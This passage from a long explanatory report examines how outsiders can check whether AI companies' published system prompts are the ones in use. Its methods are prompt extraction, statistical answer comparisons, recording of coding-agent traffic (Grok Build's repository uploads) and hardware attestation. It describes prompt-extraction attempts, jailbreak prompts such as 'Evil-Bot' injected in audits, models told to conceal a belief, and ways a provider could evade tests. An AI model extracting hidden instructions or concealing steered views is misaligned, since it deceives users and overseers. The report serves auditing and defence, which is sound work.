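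Even a genuine prompt may never have reached users. A prompt that leaked in February 2025 from Windsurf, a programming tool made by Codeium, promised the model a billion dollars for good work. Willison recorded a Windsurf engineer's reply that the prompt was only for research and development and was not used in production. Only the company has vouched for this, but it is plausible because companies test many prompts. Repeated extraction from the live product is much better evidence of deployment than a file of unknown origin.

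### Grok 4 Heavy's apparent secrecy

On 12 July 2025, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok for subscribers paying $300 a month, would not reveal its system prompt. The report came from an anonymous user through the programmer Jeremy Howard. When the user asked for the prompt, the reply after 98 seconds was that the model couldn't show it. The user then asked whether its instructions forbade this, and the answer was yes. Sometimes the model began to print the prompt and then stopped. xAI had said that it didn't protect its prompts, so it appeared to have reversed its policy without announcing the change.

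Willison soon added two updates to his post that weakened the case. He first noted that the cause might be a display fault. Grok's prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the interface failed to show correctly, so a full answer could look blank or broken. Another user's screenshot supported this explanation. Without the formatting, Grok 4 Heavy displayed what looked like a system prompt.

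The second update cast doubt on the screenshot because Grok 4 Heavy can search the web and might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online. In that case, the screenshot was not evidence of Heavy's own prompt, which might be secret by policy after all. Willison concluded that nobody could tell for sure without knowing more about how Grok 4 Heavy produces its answers.

The model's "yes" is weak evidence because the user had suggested the explanation in the question, and models tend to go along with suggestions. A sentence specific to Heavy that appeared nowhere online would have been much better evidence. xAI's openness made this check harder, because once a company has published one prompt, a model with web access can recite it whatever its actual instructions are.

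### GPT-5's hidden API prompt

The August 2025 evidence for a hidden prompt in GPT-5's API is much stronger, because the model gave the correct date without Willison supplying it.

The date alone doesn't show what else was there. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a longer text that begins with the date and then states that the model is answering through an API and that software may need to read its output. The text also sets "oververbosity", the level of detail in the final answer, to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and tells the model to defer to any preference the programmer has stated. It lists the channels the model may write to and sets something called "Juice" to 64, without explanation.

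The odd phrase "desired oververbosity" also appears in the earlier ChatGPT leaks that inclined Willison to trust the text. As a further check, he asked GPT-5 what its oververbosity setting was, and it answered about 3 out of 10. His question supplied the word but not the number, so the test was fair, though small. A model with no such setting might well have guessed 3, since a low number suits a model that gives short answers. If it would guess 3 one time in five, the answer multiplies the odds that Hughes's text is genuine by five, but only for that line and not for the "Juice" setting.

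Willison asked for official documentation of everything OpenAI sends to the model. The instructions themselves seem harmless, but he objected that programmers were building products on top of text they couldn't read.

### What a perfect copy would miss

If an extracted prompt contains even one genuine line missing from the published version, the company has left something out. But even a complete copy of the text the model received can't show that nothing else exists.

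According to the published Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic may send Claude extra reminders when a classifier (a program that screens conversations) detects something or when another condition is met. The prompt lists six, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and one for long conversations, but doesn't include their text. Someone who extracts the prompt at the start of an innocuous chat won't find these reminders, because Anthropic hasn't sent them yet. To see the cyber warning, they would need to have a conversation that triggers it and then get Claude to quote it.

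Users may also be talking to a different model from the one they chose. According to the same page, Anthropic redirects some questions from Fable to Opus 5 for safety reasons, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If an extraction attempt triggers the switch, the user could get an exact copy of Opus 5's prompt instead of Fable's.

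## Statistical tests of whether a published prompt is the one in use

Statistical tests use only a model's answers to ordinary questions, so unlike prompt extraction, they don't depend on the model quoting its instructions accurately. An instruction to be brief or pious changes those answers even if the model never mentions it. An outsider can therefore run a second copy of the model with the published prompt, ask both copies the same questions, and check whether their answers differ by more than chance.

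A chatbot rarely answers a question twice in the same words, so any two batches of answers will differ somewhat even under identical prompts. Most of the work in these tests is measuring that ordinary difference.

### Prompt Detective

Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) proposed a test called Prompt Detective in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*. They designed it for companies that suspect someone of using their secret prompt without permission, but it applies equally well to a published prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025) describe the test's steps in *Don't Change My View*.

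The tester writes a few questions and puts each one several times to the live service, and equally often to a reference copy of the model running the published prompt. A separate program, a sentence-embedding model, converts every answer into a list of numbers called a vector, and answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tester then averages the vectors from the service to get $\mu_1$ and those from the reference copy to get $\mu_2$. The similarity of the two averages is the cosine of the angle between them:

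$$s=\frac{\mu_1\cdot\mu_2}{\|\mu_1\|\,\|\mu_2\|}.$$

This is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

To see how low $s$ might fall by chance, the tester repeatedly pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups of the original size and recalculates $s$. If the two prompts are the same, the labels "service" and "reference" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like any random one. The p-value is the share of random groupings whose $s$ is no higher than the real grouping's. If it is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the tester concludes that the prompts differ. The tester shuffles answers only within each question because answers about school prayer would differ from answers about inequality under any prompt.

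### A worked example

Suppose the tester asks one question and collects five answers from each side. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but let these have two. If the service's answers average (4, 3) and the reference copy's average (3, 4), then

$$s=\frac{4\times 3+3\times 4}{5\times 5}=0.96.$$

That looks like close agreement, but it may still be unusually low for this question.

There are 252 ways to split ten answers into two groups of five, but only 126 are distinct because swapping the groups leaves the similarity unchanged. If the real split has the lowest similarity, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Ten answers to one question can't produce a smaller p-value, however different the prompts are. If nine other splits had similarities at least as low, the p-value would be 10/126, or about 0.08, and the same similarity of 0.96 would not count as a difference.

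With one question and three answers per side, there are ten distinct splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 and the test can't give a significant result. Adding a second question lowers this minimum. With five answers per side to each of two questions, there are 252 × 252 splits, half of them distinct, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00003. With more questions, there are too many splits to list, so testers use a random sample of them.

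A p-value of 0.008 means that if the prompts were the same, a similarity this low would turn up 0.8% of the time. It is not the probability that the prompts are the same, which also depends on how plausible a difference was before the test.

### Looking for ideological steering

Kröger and Barkett used the test to watch a model for changes in its religious or political slant. They treated the first batch of answers as a baseline and a significant difference in a later batch as a reason to look more closely. To see how well this works, they altered some system prompts and left others unchanged as controls. Each experiment used five general questions, such as how the model feels when a public figure thanks God in a speech.

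The first experiment added a religious belief to a short prompt, for example by telling the model it was a Christian who believed the Bible was true. The second made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory, such as a faked Moon landing, and told it not to say so openly. The questions were about subjects like schools and inequality and never mentioned the theory. Both experiments used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The third used the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository and a conservative Christian version of it written for the experiment.

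| Alteration | Altered prompts missed | False alarms on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 9 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Concealed conspiracy theory | 1 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian version of the Grok 4 prompt | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most impressive, because a reader of those answers might well have noticed nothing. Oddly, the openly religious prompts were harder to detect, perhaps because some of the added beliefs, such as agnosticism, are close to how these models answer anyway.

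The Grok result is the most relevant to published prompts because it involved a long prompt that a company had actually written. But the test used only one altered version, so the 37 successes are repeats of a single comparison. That version was also heavily altered, with several new passages telling Grok to favour traditional values, limited government and "biblical values". A single missing line would probably be harder to detect.

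Kröger and Barkett describe the unaltered text as the prompt "as deployed by xAI", which is the claim an outsider would want to check. They supplied both prompts themselves, so their experiment shows that the test can tell the published Grok prompt from a different one. They did not test whether the live Grok was using the published prompt, and they could not include the unpublished prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies.

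The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt, which hardly anyone would care about, can produce a detectable difference. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A tester who checks one topic every day at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes.

### How strong a trace a prompt leaves

Prompts influence some answers much more than others. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus. They wrote three system prompts for each of eight sets of standard test questions: an original, a paraphrase to represent a stolen copy, and a prompt for a different task in the same field.

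On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers. The figure was 43% for school mathematics problems, since prompts affect how a model sets out its reasoning. It was under 2% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because a factual question tends to get the same answer under any prompt. A tester should therefore choose questions whose answers vary with the prompt.

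Chen and colleagues scored each question by how much closer the suspect's answers were to the original's than the unrelated prompt's answers were. They summarised the results with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the copies is higher than a randomly chosen score from the unrelated prompts. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The average AUC was 0.876 when the suspect and the original ran on the same model, and 0.725 when they ran on different models.

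One added sentence could defeat the method. On MNLI, a task in which the model says whether one statement follows from another, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance, when Chen and colleagues put an instruction to use a formal academic tone before the copied prompt. The same instruction made almost no difference on MMLU. Answers on MNLI are short, so a change of style can alter most of the text being compared.

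The more serious problem for someone checking a published prompt is that the method measures resemblance and can't establish that two texts are the same. This suits a prompt owner who wants to catch thieves who reword the text, and the method still worked after a complete rewrite, with an AUC of at least 0.889. But a published prompt that omits one important sentence would resemble the deployed prompt at least as closely as a rewrite does, so it could also count as a match.

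Its rule for reaching a verdict is also lenient. The tester asks 25 questions and declares a copy if the suspect's answers are closer to the original's than the baseline's are on more than half of them. Chen and colleagues calculate that this catches over 99.9% of copies if the questions are independent. But they also assume that an unrelated prompt's answers will, on average, be as close to the original's as the baseline's are. Such a prompt would be closer on about half the questions, so the test would declare it a copy about half the time. A tester would need a much stricter threshold before accusing anyone.

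### Telling a new prompt from a new model

These comparisons are easiest to interpret if the model stays fixed. If a company replaces the model, the answers change, which looks like the effect of a new prompt. Researchers have developed tests for swapped models, mainly because many firms sell access to models they did not make and can save money by running a cheaper version. A common way to make a model cheaper to run is quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely.

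Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced a widely used test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects answers to the same questions from the service and from a trusted copy, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If the models are the same, an answer from the service should resemble the trusted copy's answers as much as it resembles the service's other answers. With about ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the model Meta had released.

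Some differences of this kind have innocent causes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it detected a difference every time. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted the rest of the text and so affected a test that compares texts position by position. When they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

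A system prompt can also make an honest provider look dishonest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to otherwise unchanged models. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and Zhu and colleagues' test did so in 53%. This is partly good news for someone checking prompts, because it means the tests respond to hidden instructions. But a positive result from either test doesn't show whether the prompt, the model or the formatting is responsible.

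Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at which tools a model chooses instead of its text. They offered models several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and recorded the choices in 20 scenarios with 50 attempts each. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and changing the prompt seldom alters them. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models. When a system prompt had been added, it wrongly reported that the model had been swapped in only 7% of cases.

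The two kinds of test are more informative together than alone. If a service's tool choices match the reference but its text does not, a hidden prompt is a likely explanation. Wang and colleagues found some support for this among commercial services. Where their test disagreed with the text-based one, the pattern was consistent with a separate check based on token counts. Token counts can reveal a prompt added by the provider because the service then processes more tokens than the user sent. A company could defeat this check by leaving its own additions out of the reported count.

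### Providers that substitute only some answers

A dishonest provider doesn't have to replace every answer. It could send a fraction $q$ of questions to a cheaper model, so that users get a mixture:

$$P_{\text{live}}=(1-q)\,P_{\text{claimed}}+q\,P_{\text{other}}.$$

The company could also look for questions that seem to come from a tester and have the genuine model answer them. A tester who sends the same 25 strange questions ten times each is easy to spot.

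Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test for this situation. The tester takes 100 ordinary questions from real conversations, asks the service each one once, and gets 100 answers to each from a trusted copy of the model on their own computer. The tester then uses the copy to score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens fall, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The service's answer to each question is ranked against the 100 local ones, so an answer that scores higher than 37 of them has a rank of 0.37. If the service runs the same model, every position is equally likely, and the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bunching is evidence of a difference, and the standard Cramér–von Mises test gives the p-value.

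Zhu and colleagues measured performance by raising the substituted share from none to all and averaging the detection rate across that range. (They call this average an AUC, but the term means something different in the fingerprinting study.) When the substitute was heavily quantised, to 4 bits per number, the average detection rate was between 39% and 64%, depending on the model. For two of the three models, the test failed to detect a milder 8-bit version, flagging it about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

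The test was far better at detecting hidden instructions. When Zhu and colleagues secretly added a jailbreak prompt to some of the questions, the average detection rate was between 86% and 90%. However, these prompts made the model play characters such as "Evil-Bot", and an added line about how to treat news sources would change its answers much less.

A newer method can detect substitution in a smaller share of answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, count the service's most unusual answers, because a few substituted answers can disappear in an average but still stand out individually. With a few hundred requests, they detected a provider that substituted 10% of its answers, and the method's false alarm rate stayed within the permitted limit on all 26 honest services they tried.

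These tests do not show how much a determined company could hide. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked and could reroute the most revealing questions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Cai and colleagues found that simple comparisons of outputs fail because the outputs of honest services vary too, and that this led them towards attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it is running.

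### Getting a reference copy

Zhu and colleagues' test requires the tester to run a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for models that anyone can download. Nobody outside Anthropic or xAI can run such a copy of the current Claude or Grok. The tester's best substitute is the company's API, which lets the tester set the system prompt.

The official API is a good reference for testing a reseller. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's API as the reference for nine OpenAI models, and their test distinguished all nine. But when outsiders test OpenAI itself, the company controls both sides of the comparison. The API may run a different version of the model from the chat app, or add its own hidden prompt, as GPT-5's API apparently did.

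Even an honest company would probably fail a direct comparison. Suppose a tester pastes Anthropic's published prompt into the API and compares the answers with those from the Claude app. If typing errors can produce a statistically significant difference, the tool descriptions and other text missing from the archive very likely can too. The tester would then have confirmed only that the published prompt is incomplete, which Anthropic already admits.

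A better design would compare the live app with two reference copies, one running the published prompt and the other running the longer leaked one. If the app's answers matched the leaked version and clearly differed from the published one, that would be evidence that the additional text was genuine and in use. The evidence would be stronger if the questions were about matters that only the leaked text covers.

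Outsiders can test for a brief change, such as the 16-hour update behind Grok's antisemitic posts, only if someone collected enough answers while it was live, because nobody can question the old service afterwards. Continuous monitoring is feasible for APIs that reveal the probabilities of the model's next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details.

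*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. It finds inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to give different responses, so that a small change noticeably shifts which one it gives. Monitoring of this kind detects changes from the starting state but, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out, doesn't establish what that state was. A hidden instruction already in place when the monitoring began would be part of the baseline.

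### When the test finds nothing

If the p-value is above the threshold, Prompt Detective returns "Insufficient evidence". The prompts may be the same, or the tester may have asked too few questions or the wrong ones. Five questions about religion, for example, are unlikely to expose an instruction about elections. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, likewise notes that passing an equality test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples it used.

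A negative result is more informative if the tester has measured what the test can detect. They could add a known instruction to the reference copy, run the whole procedure many times and count how often it detects the addition. If it detected a planted political instruction in 95% of runs, a negative result on the live service would be decent evidence against an instruction of about that strength on that subject, but not against weaker instructions or ones on other subjects.

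Rare instructions are the hardest case. Suppose an instruction affects one query in 1,000. The probability that it affects at least one of $n$ random queries is $1-0.999^n$, and for this to reach 95%,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

The tester thus needs about 3,000 queries to have a good chance of getting a single affected answer, and one is not enough to detect the effect. Prompt Detective would average it with 2,999 normal answers, leaving a difference too small to notice. Counting unusual answers is more promising, but Mei and colleagues detected a 10% substitution, which is a hundred times as frequent as the affected answers here.

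A tester who suspects a specific instruction needs far fewer questions. Random questions would rarely have touched on Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, but someone who suspected it could have asked about that subject every time, and a few dozen answers might have been enough to detect it. Targeted questions don't help if the instruction applies only to users in another place, since no question from the tester's own account would reveal it.

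## Inspecting the software: xAI's Grok Build and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

With an ordinary chatbot, outsiders can test only the answers, because everything else happens on the company's servers. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks, are easier to inspect because part of the software, the client, runs on the user's computer. The client gathers files, puts together much of the model's input and sends it to the company. Users can record what the client sends and, for some agents, read its source code. In July 2026 an independent researcher recorded the traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, and found that it was uploading people's entire code repositories.

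### Recording what Grok Build sent

*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so a plain recording would be unreadable. cereblab therefore ran mitmproxy, a program that sits between the client and the server, decrypts each message, saves a copy and passes it on. A client normally rejects such an intermediary because it lacks a valid certificate, the electronic document that identifies a server. But a computer's owner can set it to trust the intermediary's certificates, and Grok Build then accepted them. Some programs accept only their own company's certificates, which makes their traffic harder to record.

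cereblab also planted files containing unique marker phrases, so that any copy in the traffic could be traced to a particular file. One contained fake passwords. When Grok read it, the client sent the passwords to the model unredacted. Any agent that relies on a remote model has to send it the text it is working on, so this was careless but not very surprising.

The second channel was unexpected. cereblab ran Grok on a real project and told it to reply "OK" without opening any files. The client still uploaded the whole repository as a git bundle, a single file containing every tracked file and the project's history. cereblab unpacked the recorded bundle and found the marker from a file that Grok had never opened. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

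To measure the uploading, cereblab made a 12 GB repository of random files. By the time cereblab stopped recording, the channel to the model had carried 192 KB and the storage channel 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much. xAI's server accepted every storage upload. The uploads continued even after the free usage limit ran out and the server began refusing requests to the model, so they were not part of answering the user.

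Press coverage made these figures sound more like everyday use than they were. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the coding task required just 192 kilobytes. But that run had no ordinary coding task, and cereblab did not keep the prompt, so 192 KB is only the amount sent to the model. The 5.10 GiB upload happened under default settings. cereblab turned off "Improve the model" in a separate run on the real project, which showed that the setting did not stop the uploads, but the bundle in that run was only about 152 KB.

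cereblab had at first concluded the opposite, that the large uploads failed and the data never left the computer. That conclusion came from measuring the traffic of a single process. A different process was doing the uploading, and some of the data went straight to Google's storage servers without passing through xAI's. Anyone who had stopped at the first measurement would have cleared the program.

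The recordings establish that the data left the computer and that xAI's server accepted it. They don't show whether xAI trained on the code or whether its staff looked at it. There is some evidence that uploads also happened on another machine. A user called wetlink, commenting on the report, had the same program file, which wetlink and cereblab confirmed by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes. Logs from wetlink listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. A queued upload may never be sent, as cereblab had warned, but the recordings make it likely that many of these were.

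### What xAI changed and what it promised

The uploads stopped on 13 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the forum of that name, cereblab tested the same version six more times and saw none. The program on cereblab's computer had not changed, so xAI must have stopped the uploads from its server, which now sent the program a setting that disabled codebase uploads. Another developer, Peter Dedene, found the same setting on his account.

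Any user can repeat this check on their own account, but nobody outside xAI can see which settings its server sends to other accounts or will send later. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so at that point xAI could have turned the uploads back on without users installing an update.

xAI also made a claim about the past. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, the company said that all users had always been able to disable uploads and that it had respected their choice. This seems to contradict cereblab's results, but it may be literally true. "Improve the model" controlled whether xAI could train on a user's data. Uploads had a different switch, a line in a configuration file on the user's computer, and wetlink found that this line blocked repository uploads even when other settings forced them on.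 Few users can have known to look for it, since cereblab found no mention of the uploads in the installation script or quickstart guide. Whether the switch had "always" worked is a question about older versions that nobody seems to have tested.

The company also pointed users to the /privacy command. cereblab tested this too and found that it controls how long xAI keeps data but doesn't stop the client from sending it. In late July, Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded that xAI had updated its documentation to explain the command and a consent screen for data retention.

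For people whose code xAI already had, the most important promise was Elon Musk's statement that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". Axios pointed out that it was unclear how customers could verify this. They can see data leave their computers but not what happens to the copies. Even an auditor with inside access would find it much easier to confirm that a particular storage area was empty than that no backup existed elsewhere. CyberInsider noted that xAI had not said how many users were affected, what exactly it had kept or for how long, so outsiders don't know how much there was to delete.

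### The published source code

On 15 July xAI published Grok Build's source code. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) invited readers to see "exactly how it works", including how the client assembles the model's context. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code, all in a single commit, so readers could not see how the program had developed or when the uploads began.

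The code contained one system prompt for the main agent and another for subagents, which are additional runs of the model that take on part of a task. The subagent prompt instructed the model not to reveal its contents to the user, but the main prompt, oddly, did not. Willison also found remnants of the upload code, which xAI appeared to have disabled. One function now only returned an error.

Publishing the prompt in Grok Build's source code is better than publishing it in xAI's repository of chat prompts, where staff copied the texts over by hand. A user who compiles Grok Build from the public source and runs it gets a client that uses the prompt they read. But most people install the ready-made program and need a way to tell whether it was built from the same source.

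So far they have none. An independent analysis, also titled *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), examined the official Mac version 0.2.102. The program reported that it was built from an internal commit that does not exist in the public repository and does not match the revision recorded there. The mismatch may only be a difference in numbering, since SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the introduction to the code, explains that xAI periodically copies the code from a private repository. The company's digital signature proves who distributed the program but not which source code went into it.

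The usual remedy is a reproducible build, a build process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same program file. Outsiders can then compile the source themselves and compare the result's hash with the official program's. xAI has published ordinary build instructions but not a reproducible build. It also seems to have prepared the release in a hurry. Gergely reports in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that the engineer Elliot Arledge found the program's tests would not compile as published, with more than 190 errors. After he fixed the cause, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed.

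Outsiders also can't use the published code to determine what the earlier version did. The public history is missing the commit behind version 0.2.93, which cereblab had tested, so nobody can compare the code before and after the uploads stopped. cereblab's recordings remain the best evidence about that version but are only weak evidence about later ones.

xAI has at least kept the code more current than its chat prompts. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) recorded an update the day after the release, and Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5163763e703c* (2026) recorded another on 15 August. The GitHub listing of SpaceXAI showed a further update on 10 September.

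### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an open-source client. Gergely correctly argues that a secret upload function would be visible in its code, but someone would still have to find it among 950,933 lines, by Willison's count. Prompts are easier to find because they are written in ordinary English and are usually in their own files.

Anthropic keeps the source code of Claude Code private. Ship or Skip's *Claw Code vs Grok Build* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published files that revealed the program's internal structure. Such a leak exposes only one version. Recording the program's network traffic is more dependable because users can repeat it after each update. cereblab recorded several competing agents for comparison, and The Hacker News reports that neither Claude Code nor Codex uploaded a repository. Google's Gemini tool didn't upload one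 while idle, but it hit a usage limit before the test on a realistic task could finish.

If the client includes the system prompt in its request, the user can read it in the same recordings, with the variables filled in and the tool descriptions attached. This is much better evidence than prompt extraction, which relies on the model to reproduce the text accurately. It is also better than a template in the source code, where the variables are still blank.

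However, neither the client's source code nor a recording of its traffic would reveal text that the company's server adds after receiving a request, as OpenAI's apparently did with GPT-5's API. To rule out such additions, a user needs evidence about the software running on the server.

### How Private Cloud Compute identifies its software

Apple built a system that provides such evidence, although its purpose is to protect users' data, not to disclose prompts. Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs the Apple Intelligence features that need a larger model than a phone can handle. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that neither outsiders nor staff can access the personal data people send to it. Willison (2024) was most impressed by Apple's attempt to let experts verify that its servers run the same software they have examined. Users of the official Grok Build program can't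 make this kind of check.

The method is attestation, which works in four steps:

1. Apple prepares a software image, which contains the programs a server will run, and computes its hash.
2. Apple publishes the image and records the hash in a public log.
3. When a server starts, a security component in its chip, the Secure Enclave, checks the software and signs a statement of what is running. It does this with a key that it generates and protects itself.
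4. Before a user's phone sends any data, it checks the signature and whether the log lists the software. If either check fails, the phone does not send the data.

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the part of Apple's security guide that covers the Secure Enclave. The fourth step separates Apple's system from ordinary publication, because users' phones would not communicate with a server running software missing from Apple's log. Grok, by contrast, continues to work if xAI forgets to update its prompt repository.

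The log has to be append-only, meaning that Apple can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without detection. A simple way to achieve this is to compute a running summary of the log. If $e_n$ is the newest entry and $H$ is the hash function, the new summary is

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,e_n),$$

where the bars mean that one text follows the other. Each summary depends on all the entries before it. If Apple changed the third entry in a log of a thousand, the third summary and every later one would change, and anyone who had kept an old summary would notice. Real logs generally arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets a phone confirm one entry among a million by checking about 20 hashes.

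Attestation lets users confirm which software is running, but someone still has to find out what that software does. Apple supplies tools that let researchers inspect each release, check that the log is consistent and start the server software on a Mac, according to a summary on iphonewalle.netlify.app (2024). Apple also pays for reports of flaws. AppleInsider reports that the top reward is $1 million, for showing how to run any code with any privileges on the servers. But Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers must study the rest in compiled form, which is slow.

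Researchers who have read a server's image also need to know which settings it accepts from outside and what those settings can do. Apple's guide has an appendix on settings that can change while the software is running, according to a contents list on ConductAtlas. xAI used this kind of setting to stop Grok Build's uploads, and the program's hash stayed the same.

### Attesting a system prompt

Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, distinguishes between a promise about how a service handles data and technical limits on what the service can do. Published prompts are still promises, but a chat company could bring them closer to technical limits by adapting Apple's steps.

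The most direct way would be to put the system prompt inside the software image, so that the image's hash covered it. But the company would then have to build a new image and restart its servers each time it changed a comma. A better design would separate the prompt from the program that assembles the model's input:

$$P=f(T,D,v).$$

Here $P$ is the deployed prompt, $T$ is the template, $D$ is the set of tool descriptions, $v$ is the set of values that fill the blanks, and $f$ is the assembling program. The program rarely changes, so it can go in the image. The company would log the hashes of $T$ and $D$ separately, along with the texts, and the program would not load any template or tool description missing from the log. At the start of each conversation, the hardware would sign a statement containing the hashes of the image, the template and the tool descriptions, and the user's app would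 check all three.

The variables need more care, because a slot that accepts any text can hide an instruction. The program could accept only a date in the date slot, and only "on" or "off" for a setting such as web search. The user's app could display the user's own details, such as a name or saved preferences, exactly as the model receives them. A slot like dynamic_prompt in xAI's Grok 3 template, whose contents the public can't see, would accept only text the company had logged. The same rule would have to apply to text added later in a conversation, such as the reminders Anthropic sends to Claude when a classifier detects something.

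A company might reasonably want to keep some of those reminders secret so that people can't plan around them. It could log the hash of each one and withhold the text. It would first attach a long random number to the text, so that nobody could find a short text by hashing many guesses. The logged hash would still commit the company to one wording. A regulator or external evaluator who later saw the text and the random number could recompute the hash and confirm that this wording was in use on a given day. The public would at least know how many secret texts there were and when each one changed.

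Frequent changes would add little data to the log. A hash made with the common function SHA-256 is 32 bytes long, so a company that ran 50 variants of its prompt and changed each of them ten times a day would add 16,000 bytes of hashes daily, which is less than the text of this section. Whoever altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have had to log the new text first, or the servers would have refused to load it. The log would also list instructions meant for users in a single country, and anyone anywhere could read them.

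Apple writes the phone software that does the checking, but many people use chatbots in a web browser, which loads the page's code from the AI company on every visit. A dishonest company could send one user a page that skips the checks. To guard against this, users would need a separately installed app or browser extension whose code others had examined. The company could also show one user a false log, so independent organisations would have to keep copies of the log and compare them.

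The statement would also have to identify the model, since a company could train an instruction into the model instead of putting it in the prompt. A hash of the model's weights would identify it without disclosing them. If a service switches models partway through, as Anthropic does when it redirects some questions from Fable to Opus 5, the user would need a new statement for that reply. Even a full statement would only establish what the model received, not whether it followed the instructions.

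All of this requires trusting the hardware and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware, particularly with physical access to the machine, which a company has in its own data centre.

### Prototypes and mathematical proofs

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, applies attestation to safety testing. It proposes running a test inside a protected area of a computer that neither the AI company nor the auditor can look into. The company supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test questions, and neither sees what the other supplied. The hardware then attests to the result, and users can later verify that they are using the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

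The same approach could tie a system card to a prompt, which matters because a different prompt can change the test results. If the signed result included the prompt's hash, users could check whether the live product still used the same prompt.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the reliance on secure hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret data used. A company could publish a commitment to its model and prompt, which would work like the hash of a secret reminder, and then prove that a particular answer came from that model, that prompt and the user's question. If the server had added a line to the prompt, the company could not produce a valid proof.

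The obstacle is that proving every reply would take too long. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model of that size does the underlying computation in about a second, and the leading chatbots run on much larger models. A company could instead commit to all its answers and prove only a few that outsiders picked at random afterwards. This would probably catch an instruction added to every conversation, but it would usually miss one that affected very few.

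### Whether anyone attests a prompt today

As of October 2026, no major chatbot developer appears to attest its system prompts. Anthropic archives its prompts on web pages, but no server signature links those pages to the text Claude receives. xAI's chat prompts also lack such a signature, and the independent analysis of Grok Build found nothing linking even the client program to its published source code.

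Apple comes closest to letting outsiders verify a system prompt. If it includes a model's instructions in a published image, the attestation covers them, though not text that arrives later with a request or through a changeable setting. A smaller service that runs a freely available model on secure hardware could get the same result by putting its prompt in the image. For Anthropic, the core prompts would be easy to include, since it already publishes them. It would also have to log the tool descriptions and the reminders, or at least their hashes, and let outsiders examine the program that assembles Claude's input.

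## The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, and the indexes that score it

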